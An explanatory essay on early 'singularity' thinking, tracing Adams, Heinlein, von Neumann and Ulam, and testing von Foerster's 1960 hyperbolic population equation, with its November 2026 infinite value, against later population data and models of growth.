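# Singularity Thinking in the 1960s: The Claim That Technology Would Outrun Expectations

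## What the idea claims and where it came from before 1960

In a 1961 essay in the magazine *Analog*, the American rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine wrote that things were going to happen "much faster than we think", and with "much wilder implications than we have considered". The anthologist Judith Merril shortened the essay and reprinted it as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961).

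Readers today usually associate such statements with the "technological singularity", the idea that technical progress is speeding up towards a point where existing ways of understanding human affairs no longer work. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave that phrase its present meaning in 1983 and 1993, when he linked it to the creation of minds greater than human ones. Stine had no such theory, but he was one of several writers, some much earlier, who reached similar conclusions from evidence as varied as coal output, population counts, the speed of vehicles and the prospect of machines that design machines.

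This literature tends to mix four claims. The first is accelerating change, meaning that the rate of technological change itself rises over time. The second is that change outpaces forecasts, so events arrive sooner than informed people expect. The third is that a technology's second-order effects, meaning its consequences for work, family life or politics beyond its intended use, turn out wider than anyone foresaw. Some writers add a fourth, that nobody can foresee the future at all beyond a certain point. Vinge later made this claim stricter, with a prediction limit that begins once minds greater than ours shape events. Stine's sentence makes the second claim and, with "wilder implications," the third. He makes the first a little later, when he expects the next ten years to bring as much change as the previous twenty-five.

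Each claim can hold without the others. Computer chips are a case of acceleration in which the first forecast was still too fast. The engineer Gordon Moore projected in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every twelve months, and Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, a mailing-list post about forecasting from curves, points out that people later restated the rule as every eighteen months. Forecasts can also lag where nothing accelerates, since anyone who expects invention to stop will fall behind even if it continues at its old pace.

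Change can also be broad without being fast. Birth control spread over decades, yet when the science fiction writer L. Sprague de Camp reviewed late Victorian predictions in Galaxy's *Where Were We?* (1952), he found that the prophets had generally missed it, along with widespread divorce. Accelerating growth can be predictable. A bank deposit at compound interest gains more money each year than the year before, and a clerk can work out the balance a century ahead. A research programme that advanced slowly at a constant pace for two hundred years, however, might end in a machine whose plans no human could anticipate. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the others. An invention that arrives ten years early shows that the people who dated it were wrong, but not whether the general pace is rising.

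### Three laws of growth

Accelerating change leads to different futures depending on its form, and three equations cover most of what the writers of the period had in mind. In each, x is the quantity that grows (people, horsepower, miles per hour), x' is its rate of change, and a is a positive constant.

Exponential growth follows x' = ax. The quantity grows at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time is fixed at 0.693/a. It can become enormous, but it is finite at every date.

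Hyperbolic growth follows x' = ax². The percentage growth rate is ax, which rises as x rises, as it might if every new inventor also made all the existing inventors more productive. If x starts at x₀, the solution is x = x₀/(1 − ax₀t). The denominator falls to zero at t = 1/(ax₀), a date called a finite-time singularity, and the formula gives infinity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula stops describing anything real by then, and probably some time before.

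Logistic growth follows x' = ax(1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the term in parentheses is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. The growth rate x' peaks when x reaches half of K and then falls, which produces an S-curve.

Suppose that a quantity first doubles in 32 years and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years and so on, which add up to 64, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 64. The hyperbolic law produces this pattern because going from x to 2x takes 1/(2ax) years, so a quantity twice as large doubles in half the time. If the first doubling takes 32 years, ax₀ equals 1/64 and the solution is x = 64x₀/(64 − t). The table compares this solution with an exponential that doubles every 32 years and a logistic curve that has the same constant a as the exponential and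 a ceiling at ten times the starting value.

| Year | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 48 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 56 | 8 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 16 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 63 | 64 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 64 | infinite | 4 | 3.1 |

During the first sixteen years the three columns never differ by much more than six per cent, so they would be hard to tell apart using untidy historical figures. All three accelerate over that period, and the logistic curve in this example keeps steepening for about a century, until it reaches half its ceiling. A logarithmic vertical scale helps, because on it an exponential becomes a straight line, a hyperbola bends upwards and a logistic curve bends towards the horizontal, but the bend is visible only once enough of the curve lies in the past. Evidence that change has been accelerating therefore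 does not show where it is going, and writers before 1960 seldom made this distinction carefully.

### Acceleration as a law of history

The historian Henry Adams went furthest in turning acceleration into a law. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography *The Education of Henry Adams*, he used coal to measure progress. He roughly estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Part of the increase came from better engines, which got three or four times as much work out of a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840.

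Adams then tried the ratio on ocean steamers. He started from 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halved the figure for every decade back to 1835, which gave him 234 horsepower. He thought this accurate enough for his purposes, but he named no actual ship of 1835, so the test mostly repeats his own assumption.

So far this is plain exponential growth at about seven per cent a year. Adams's stronger claim, that the doubling time itself has been shrinking, depends on the period before 1820, for which he had no figures. He suggested a doubling period of fifty years for the eighteenth century, or perhaps twenty-five, and carried the same ratio back to 1400 "to save trouble". He thought the exact period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself. He also proposed squaring the force of one century to get the force of the next, but conceded that any other formula would do as well.

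Adams still drew large conclusions. If the pace of the nineteenth century held, he expected the Americans of the year 2000 to control unlimited power and to think in "complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind". He recalled that scientists of the 1850s had wrongly assumed the acceleration could not last. He thought wireless telegraphy or airships might require society to be rebuilt. The human mind had coped with every new force so far, he wrote, but this time "it would need to jump". All four claims that Stine's readers would meet in the 1960s are recognisable here, and Adams reached them from coal statistics and a good deal of metaphor. He did not commit himself to endless growth, remarking that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits.

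Five years after measuring force in *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams turned to time and put dates on the jump in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909). He borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and supposed that each phase of human thought lasts for the square root of the period before it. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years gave way in 1600 to a Mechanical Phase of 300 years. The Electric Phase that began in 1900 would last the square root of 300, about seventeen and a half years, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of some four years would follow and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted until 2000, the same calculation would put the limit at about 2025. Adams was vague about what came next. It might be a long stationary period of the kind the economist John Stuart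 Mill had foreseen, or human control of cosmic forces.

The length of the Electric Phase depends on the unit of time used. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so a historian who counts in months gets an Electric Phase of five years, while one who counts in centuries gets 173 years. The series also never ends, because repeated square roots approach one rather than zero, and further phases of a little over a year each would follow for ever. Adams reached a final date only by treating the Ethereal Phase as the last. A hyperbola would have given him a convergent series. He left the choice of formula to the physicists, however, and invited them to try another if the facts disagreed.

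Robert Heinlein's version was simpler and had a much more popular audience. His essay "Where To?", which ran directly after de Camp's article in the February 1952 issue of Galaxy, asked what ordinary life would be like in the year 2000. Heinlein drew a single rising curve to stand for the use of power, the speed of transport, the number of scientific workers, advances in mathematics and several other things at once, and he called it the curve of human achievement. He then considered four ways of continuing it:

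1. It goes flat at once, as it would for the patent official in the old story who resigned because everything had already been invented.
2. It rises more and more slowly, to a point of diminishing returns.
3. It carries on at the present rate, along a tangent. "Very daring minds", Heinlein thought, would go as far as this.
4. It keeps rising with increasing steepness.

Heinlein chose the steepening curve because he saw no mathematical, scientific or historical reason to expect any of the others. He told readers they could count on changes in the next fifty years "at least eight times as great" as those of the last fifty. If this growth was exponential, it would double about every seventeen years. But a steepening curve could also be a hyperbola or the lower half of a logistic curve. Heinlein gave no common unit for measuring changes as different as those in mathematics and passenger-miles,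 so readers could not check which curve fit.

His argument is about the burden of proof. He saw no reason to expect a slowdown, but that alone is not a reason to expect a speed-up, and he only hinted at such reasons. For instance, he said electronic "brains" would speed up technical progress "the way a war does". He also described a problem that slowed progress, which he called the "Crisis of the Librarian". Scientific knowledge had become so badly organised that it might take a lifetime to find two known facts and put them side by side.

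Heinlein also held that a "common sense" prediction is sure to be too timid, and that the more extravagant a prediction sounds, the likelier it is to come true. His own record doesn't support the second claim. He correctly predicted telephones small enough for a handbag, house telephones that record messages, and the survival of civilisation, but most of his bolder predictions failed. By 2000 nobody had explored the whole Solar System, begun building a starship, found intelligent life on Mars, conquered cancer and the common cold, or abolished the American states by constitutional amendment. His forecast that Communism would vanish from the planet was perhaps half right. Heinlein did not expect accelerating change to come from artificial minds. He listed manlike robots with manlike reactions, and any real understanding of what thought is, among the things people would not get soon, if ever.

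*We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018), a blog post about the essay, finds a more basic fault in the curve. It argues that 1900 came at the end of a great burst of invention, so a graph that starts there hides the burst and makes what follows look like a steady climb. If the curve started a couple of decades earlier, that shape would disappear. The post also questions whether anyone could show steady acceleration from the 1900s through to the 1930s.

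Adams's memories support the first point, or at least the suspicion that 1900 is a poor baseline. Before he was six, in the early 1840s, he had seen the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype become realities. The blogger thinks Heinlein was confident because several technologies happened to be on the steep part of their S-curves after 1945, while people wrote off the Depression and the two wars as anomalies. That seems right as an account of the mood, but it does not by itself show that the next cluster of steep curves would not come.

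### Von Neumann, a finite Earth and a "singularity"

John von Neumann was a Hungarian-born mathematician who had contributed to the hydrogen bomb and to the design of early computers, and by 1955 he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can we survive technology?*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) assumed, without drawing a curve, that technology was still accelerating, and asked what limits the acceleration would meet.

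Von Neumann argued that since the eighteenth century industry had provided cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, each of which made the other two more effective. He thought these advances had reduced the time things took only slightly, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. People had mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, so the units of politics, business and war had grown. For about a century and a half, they had room to expand across the globe, and this had worked as a safety factor. That room was now running out because the Earth is finite.

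His clearest example was warfare. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive as military units, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. After 1945, even without nuclear weapons, better aircraft and communications might have made Russia too small as well. A minor invention in nuclear arms could now decide a conflict in less time than the other side needed to devise a countermeasure.

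Von Neumann's argument is better than Adams's or Heinlein's because it includes a mechanism. It explains why a steady gain in speed should become a difference in kind at a particular moment, without any quantity going to infinity. The limit is on the world's capacity to absorb technology, and von Neumann was careful to say that technology itself had met no such limit. His argument is also more about second-order effects than about pace. In a passage reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he observed that even smaller technical changes than those then in prospect had profoundly transformed political and social relationships.

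Von Neumann thought the crisis would probably develop far beyond all earlier patterns before 1980, but wrote that "nobody can say" when it would end or what would replace it. He also thought it presumptuous to say firmly whether there would be a war. In his closing pages, which the web post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* excerpts, he recommended a long series of small, correct decisions, made day by day or year by year. He would have had little reason to trust this approach if he had believed that the future was about to become wholly unpredictable.

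The word "singularity" comes from a long obituary of John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. One sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) is the only record of a conversation between the two men about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These seemed to point towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

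Ulam's sentence is weaker evidence for von Neumann's views than its fame suggests. Ulam gave no date for the conversation. He put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence, on the chance that humanity might lose interest in science, but used none here, so the word "singularity" may be von Neumann's or Ulam's. The wording was at least not a late addition. Ulam sent a draft to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who then directed the Institute for Advanced Study, on 30 December 1957, and the sentence already appears in its final form in the papers of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), although Ulam described the draft as hasty and later changed phrases near the sentence.

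Read literally, the remark means that technology and ways of life are changing ever faster, that this looks like an approach to a break, and that human affairs could not continue in their familiar form beyond it. It includes no date or growth law and does not mention computers. Ulam's phrase "gives the appearance" stops short of a forecast. The remark also does not quite amount to a claim that the future is unforeseeable, since affairs could cease to continue as we know them and still change into something that a clever observer could describe in advance.

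Ulam may have meant "essential" in its mathematical sense. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles towards no value, finite or infinite, whereas a hyperbola goes to infinity. Ulam was writing for mathematicians, and on the next page he described von Neumann's way of projecting history into the future as "a sort of analytic continuation", the technical term for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. If he meant both terms technically, the remark is closer to a claim about the limits of extrapolation than to one about infinite growth. But "essential" is also an ordinary English word, and nothing in the obituary shows which sense he intended.

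On the same page, Ulam judged most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War amazingly correct. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too exclusively rational a view of how history works.

Vinge was largely responsible for making the sentence famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted it as an early version of his own idea, but noted that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of superhuman intellect. Without that, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Vinge also credited von Neumann with the word "singularity", though Ulam's indirect report can't establish that he used it. Vinge's reading of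 the substance is sound, and the *Fortune* article supports it, because the crisis there comes from energy, weapons and communications in the hands of ordinary human beings.

### After Sputnik

Until the autumn of 1957, most people could treat all this as speculation. On 4 October, the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. In her introduction to the reprint of Stine, Merril doubted that even a hundred people in August 1957 had rationally expected to live to see a man land on the Moon. She thought opinion had completely reversed by January 1958.

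Sputnik showed that earlier forecasts had been too slow, but the failure of revised forecasts was stronger evidence that technology would outrun expectations. Shortly after the launch, I. M. Levitt, who directed the Fels Planetarium in Philadelphia and had thought about space for longer than most, published a new timetable. He expected a manned rocket in space by 1968, a space station by 1980 and a journey to the Moon in about 2000. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, seven years before Levitt's date for manned space flight, even though Levitt had already adjusted his forecast for Sputnik. The episode is evidence only about forecasts of space flight, on which two rival governments were spending heavily. Still, anyone who had watched it happen would find it easy to believe that experts in every field habitually underestimated the pace of change. This helps explain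 why an engineer who had worked on rockets at the White Sands range until Sputnik could write as he did in 1961 and find readers ready to agree.

In the 1960s, nobody thought of the idea as Vinge's. He published his first stories during that decade and did not state the singularity outright until 1983. People began reading the earlier texts through his essays even later. Sullivan recommended Stine's essay to a mailing list in 1996 because he found in it many of the key ideas behind the "singularity". Stine's readers in 1961 would have had no reason to connect that word with superhuman minds.

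## Von Foerster's population equation and its infinite value in 2026

In 1960, the year before Stine's essay appeared, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science*. Von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and Mora and Amiot were his students. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of world population and put its infinite value at Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinlein's curve had no unit, and Adams had no figures for the period before 1820. Later counts could test the Illinois curve because it measured population and came with error margins and a reason for the acceleration.

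### Coalitions against nature

The derivation starts with a population of *N* individuals and their fertility minus their mortality, *a*, which von Foerster and colleagues called productivity. The population changes at the rate *dN/dt = aN*, so it grows exponentially if *a* is constant. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. This produces a logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes quite well.

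The biologist Raymond Pearl and others had forecast a series of ceilings on world population, but it passed each one without pause, according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (2021).

Von Foerster and colleagues thought communication set people apart from other creatures. Creatures that communicate poorly, they argued, play something close to a zero-sum game with many players, where one individual's gain is another's loss. People can form coalitions, and these can merge until the whole population acts as one player in a two-person game against nature. A bigger coalition is more versatile and can do more to reduce environmental hazards and improve living conditions, so they expected a to rise with N. The paper cites the build-up of societies, urbanisation and mass communication as support, but it has no measure of a coalition's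 strength, so the hypothesis depends on how well the resulting curve fits the data.

To turn it into an equation, they supposed that a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to find from the data. This gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k).

Dividing both sides by N^(1+1/k) and integrating gives kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the constant of integration. Solving for N gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

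The population N becomes infinite at t = t₀, which von Foerster and his coauthors called "doomsday". If k = 1, the equation is a simple hyperbola. The relative growth rate is k/(t₀ − t), so it depends only on the time left until t₀. Each doubling of the population uses up a fixed share of the remaining time, about half when k is close to 1.

### Twenty-four estimates and three constants

Von Foerster and colleagues searched almanacs, encyclopaedias, United Nations bulletins and demographers' books and found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They discarded figures that seemed to be copies of one another and left the 1958 value out of the calculation. They then chose the equation's constants by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data.

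| Constant | Fitted value | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| t₀, the date of the infinite value | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 years |
| K | 1.79 × 10¹¹ | ± 0.14 × 10¹¹ |
| k | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |

The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about seven per cent. Dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026 gives roughly the population the equation predicts.

The value of k is more surprising than the date. The paper had introduced productivity as a "weak function" of N, meaning that extra people would help only a little, but with k near 1, productivity rises in proportion to the population. Smith and Moore (2004) ask students to notice this in *World Population Growth*, a teaching unit built on the paper.

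The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the choice of a day was a joke. But von Foerster and his colleagues defended the year. They calculated that if Charlemagne had known the formula and the population figures of his time, he could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could now predict it to within about ten years, since they had to extrapolate only four per cent beyond their last observation.

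That percentage refers to time. Over the same period, the formula takes the population from under three billion to infinity, so it is a very long extrapolation in population, which is the quantity that matters. The Charlemagne exercise also looks weaker if it starts earlier. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports on an essay for *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who points out that somebody extrapolating Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

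The curve also fails when extended into the past. Running it backwards "for fun" gave 200,000 people a million years ago and a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers at the time thought the universe was at most 24 billion years old. Hyperbolic growth is so slow at small numbers that some other law must have governed early population growth.

### The joke and the objections

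Von Foerster and colleagues used the curve to tease both sides of the overpopulation debate. They agreed with the optimists, who believed that technology would always keep up with the number of mouths to feed. Technology had been adequate for over a hundred generations, they wrote, and would be for at least three more. They concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". The remedy they urged was a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half. The infinite value was what would follow if people did nothing.

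Even then, it was unclear how seriously the paper's authors meant all this. For *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found that an early draft had humanity "choke" to death. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and MacEachern sees stagecraft throughout the paper.

*Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The authors answered both batches, defending the mathematics and its conclusions. MacEachern found that von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter, learned at the last moment that it was a joke, and hurried to revise his reply.

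The best objection was biological. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), critics pointed out that the population's doubling time cannot become shorter than the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula's doubling time falls below that limit in the spring of 2025, a year and a half before the predicted population becomes infinite. In practice, fertility sets a much tighter limit. Kenya had one of the fastest-growing populations on record around 1980, at a little under four per cent a year, and the formula requires the same rate for the whole world by about 2001. So even somebody who fully accepted the coalition argument had good reason to expect the curve to fail a quarter of a century before it reached infinity.

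The demographer Harold Dorn went further in *Science* in 1962, predicting that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Von Foerster and colleagues replied that April with a letter on the difference between "projections" and "forecasts". The forecast did not prove unreliable as quickly as Dorn expected.

### The record since 1960

The table gives the formula's value on 1 January of each year beside the approximate number of people then alive. The actual figures for 1960 and 2011 come from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's lecture slides, *modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018). The actual figure for 1980 comes from the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *لماذا حدد علماء في 1960 الـ13 من نوفمبر 2026 لنهاية العالم؟*, and the one for 2000 comes from The Brooklyn Rail's *On Demographic Decline, World Population, and World Prospects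 for the Twenty-First Century* (2024). The 2020 figure is a rounded United Nations estimate.

| Year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1980 | 46.87 | 3.97 | 4.4 | 10% too low |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 13% too high |
| 2011 | 15.87 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 66% too high |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |

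The formula underestimated world population for more than thirty years. The mathematician James Serrin checked it in "Is Doomsday on Target?" (*Science*, July 1975). It gives about 3.6 billion for that year, while Al Bayan puts the actual population at 3.97 billion. In September 1987 the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby reported in the same journal that world population was "still ahead of schedule". About five billion people were alive that summer, and the formula gives 4.7 billion. Conventional projections did worse over the same period because, as Birchenall notes, demographers repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* collects the whole exchange from 1960 onwards.

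Writers date the end of this run anywhere from the early 1960s to 2000, mostly because they measured different things.

Population fell behind the original formula in the 1990s, according to those who have compared the two. SciTechDaily dates this to about 1993. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead at the halfway point in 1994, but no longer consistent with the model once he added data up to 2010. These dates nearly agree, since the two curves cross at about 5.6 billion people. According to the RPI slides, population tracked the equation until around 1999, which is roughly when the gap becomes easy to see on a graph.

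Those who look at the growth rate get a much earlier date. It peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to Al Bayan, and had fallen to 0.9 per cent by 2023. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reports that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen also puts the peak in the early 1960s. In 1963 the formula required growth of only 1.55 per cent, so population was growing much faster than required when the acceleration stopped. The required rate then rose while the actual rate fell, and the two crossed in the 1970s. Actual population stayed above the formula's figure for about two more decades.

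*Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) plots the growth rate against population instead of time and finds that the pattern changed in 1966. *Footprints to singularity* (Bystroff, 2021) dates the change to 1970, but uses a different curve, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

The early dates test the theory better than the early 1990s, when the formula matched the population well only because two errors cancelled out. Growth had first been faster than the formula required and then slower. Von Foerster and colleagues had claimed that productivity rises with population, but from the mid-1960s it fell while the population kept growing.

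The immediate cause of the slowdown in population growth was a fall in births. According to SciTechDaily, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut that "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposed. This happened without the "peoplo-stat", the population control mechanism described in the paper. About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, the date on which the equation gave an infinite population.

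### A new fit with current data

The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, published in the journal *Physica A*, divides the record into four periods:

- **10,000 to 3000 BCE:** growth was roughly exponential, and the population took about 2,800 years to grow 2.7-fold.
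- **3000 BCE to 1700 CE:** growth was faster than exponential, on a curve that would have reached infinity only in the year 3130.
- **1700 to 2000:** growth was close to hyperbolic, with a singularity in 2030.
- **After 2000:** the population fell away from the hyperbola.

Yakovenko's singularity date is close to the original, but he finds that the modern hyperbola applies only after about 1700. The speed of growth roughly quadrupled around then, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This makes the 1960 fit much less impressive, because one formula no longer seems to cover a hundred generations.

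Yakovenko plots the inverse of population, 1/N, which falls in a straight line towards zero if growth is hyperbolic. The plot reveals a hyperbola clearly but makes it hard to see when one ends, because large populations are squeezed together near the bottom. With his constants, the unmodified hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people in 2000, when the actual population was 6.1 billion. By that measure, population growth departed from the hyperbola well before the date he gives.

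To avoid the infinite value, Yakovenko borrows a technique from physics that bends the line away from zero, turning the singularity into a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The world's population has already passed that number. The same curve falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, which would require deaths to exceed births by an average of about 75 million a year. In 2022, births exceeded deaths by 72 million, according to The Brooklyn Rail's figures. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko concedes that his peak might come a decade or two late, but the steep decline after it seems to come more from the curve's symmetry than from anything known about families.

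### More people, more ideas

A population curve is evidence about technology only if something connects the two. Von Foerster and colleagues connected them loosely through their idea of coalitions. The economist Michael Kremer connected them more tightly in a 1993 article on population growth and technological change since one million BC. His simplest model has three steps.

1. Land is fixed, so income per person is y = AN^(α−1), where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1. Better technology raises income, and crowding lowers it.
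2. Whenever income rises above subsistence, people have more surviving children, until it falls back. Income stays at a constant level ȳ, so N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). Better technology produces more people, who are no richer than before.
3. Everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone else can use that idea without using it up. Technology therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population, A'/A = gN, where g is a constant.

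Together these give N'/N = gN/(1 − α), which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1. Population growth is then an indirect measure of technological growth, and both accelerate because more people have more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people.

Kremer also ran a test that did not involve fitting a curve. At the end of the last ice age, melting ice sheets raised the seas, which cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have been the most advanced when contact resumed after 1500, and the smallest region the least advanced. Kremer found broadly this order, using population density to measure how advanced each region was. The evidence is suggestive, but there were only four regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

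The second step no longer holds in most of the world, since richer people now tend to have fewer children. The blogger Scott Alexander made this the centre of an April 2019 essay, also released as a recording (SSC Podcast, 2019). He argued that the world economy's doubling time had been shrinking for millennia, on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but stopped shrinking around 1960. Extra wealth had previously supported more people, some of whom invented things, but it increasingly went into machines such as tractors, which cannot invent. Alexander thought that AI might restore the link between wealth and invention.

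His date fits the peak in population growth but not the number of people, which stayed ahead of the formula until the 1990s. The explanation has a harder problem. In Kremer's simplest model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population, which has nearly tripled since 1960. Technology should therefore be advancing almost three times as fast as it was then, even though population growth has slowed.

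Alexander's argument also needs the assumption that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, a possibility he mentions. If each advance makes the next one harder, so that A'/A = gN/A^b with b greater than zero, then N must grow b times as fast as A for technology to keep growing at a steady rate. A constant number of inventors would produce slower and slower percentage growth. In that case, the end of accelerating population growth could well have ended the acceleration of technology too. But the result depends on b as much as on the population curve, and b cannot be inferred from population counts.

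### Whether there was a hyperbola at all

All this assumes that long-run growth was hyperbolic. David Roodman, an economist at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tested the idea in 2020 on estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. He added random shocks to the growth equation so that it gave a range of possible futures. His middle estimate for when output would become infinite was 2047. He did not expect that to happen, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of fairly steady growth suggests. He also noted that recent growth had been slower than his model predicted.

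Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued the same year that economic history gives little support for such a curve. Many of the early figures are rough guesses, and some just fill gaps between other guesses, so a smooth curve through them may reflect the method that produced them. He also thought the curve fit mainly because growth was very slow before the Industrial Revolution and fast after it, a pattern that two or three exponentials, each steeper than the last, would also produce. Stronger evidence for the curve would be a growth rate that rose steadily with size within the pre-industrial period, but he found little sign of this.

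Population studies are similarly divided. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, held that world population followed a growth law based on the square of its size. *Global population* (2024) finds that growth sped up and slowed down several times, including a break at the fall of the Roman Empire. Yakovenko's finding that the growth pattern changed around 1700 also counts against a single hyperbola. However, he finds faster-than-exponential growth for more than four thousand years before that change, a stronger claim than Garfinkel would accept.

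Forecasts depend on which of these readings is correct. If one feedback between people and ideas drove growth throughout the record, the slowdown since the 1960s is a break in a very old pattern, and anything that restored the feedback could restart the acceleration. If growth instead came in a few jumps with separate causes, fitting a curve to the record cannot predict when the next jump will happen.

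## Stine's 1961 argument that every forecast is too conservative

In "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" (*Analog*, May 1961), G. Harry Stine argued mainly from the speed of vehicles. He knew that speed had grown in steps, one for each new kind of vehicle, but he drew one smooth curve through them all and concluded that people would travel at almost infinite speed by 1982.

Stine was born in 1928, took a physics degree in 1952 and went straight to the White Sands Proving Ground in New Mexico. The Museum of Flight's *Harry Stine* records that he ran range operations for the Navy's missile test facility from 1955 to 1957. He also helped found the hobby of model rocketry and wrote science fiction as Lee Correy. By 1961 he worked for a research and development company in New York, where he had to spot new fields early and persuade managers to pay for them. He had first used trend curves to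 plot stories, and they now helped him sell what he called a "screwball concept".

*Analog* suited such an essay. The magazine had been called *Astounding Science Fiction* until 1960. John W. Campbell, its editor since 1937, wanted stories built on plausible engineering and ran factual articles beside them. The October issue of Analog (1960) had a "science fact" piece on a self-repairing robot and Isaac Asimov's latest spoof about thiotimoline, a substance that dissolves just before anyone adds water. Campbell also promoted fringe inventions, including the Dean drive, whose inventor said it produced thrust without pushing anything backwards, so his readers were used to hearing that a revolutionary space drive might be close.

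Stine told these readers that they were behind the times. Sullivan describes one of the essay's illustrations, a 1959 drawing by the Martin Company of a couple dining in a lunar colony above a swimming pool, a zoo and a golf area. According to the caption, American business had become imaginative while science fiction kept going over its old ideas.

### From walking to rockets

Stine plotted the top speed of vehicles against time. The points he mentions are these:

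| Means of travel | Speeds and dates |
|---|---|
| On foot | 4 mph walking and 10 mph running, 30,000 BC |
| Horse | 30 mph, 2000 BC |
| Ship | almost nothing for the first rafts, 40 mph in 1800 |
| Train | 10 mph in 1830, 128 mph in 1905 |
| Aeroplane | 30 mph in 1903, 200 in the 1920s, 500 in the late 1930s, the speed of sound in 1947, twice that in 1952 |
| Rocket | orbital and escape velocity without a crew by 1961 |

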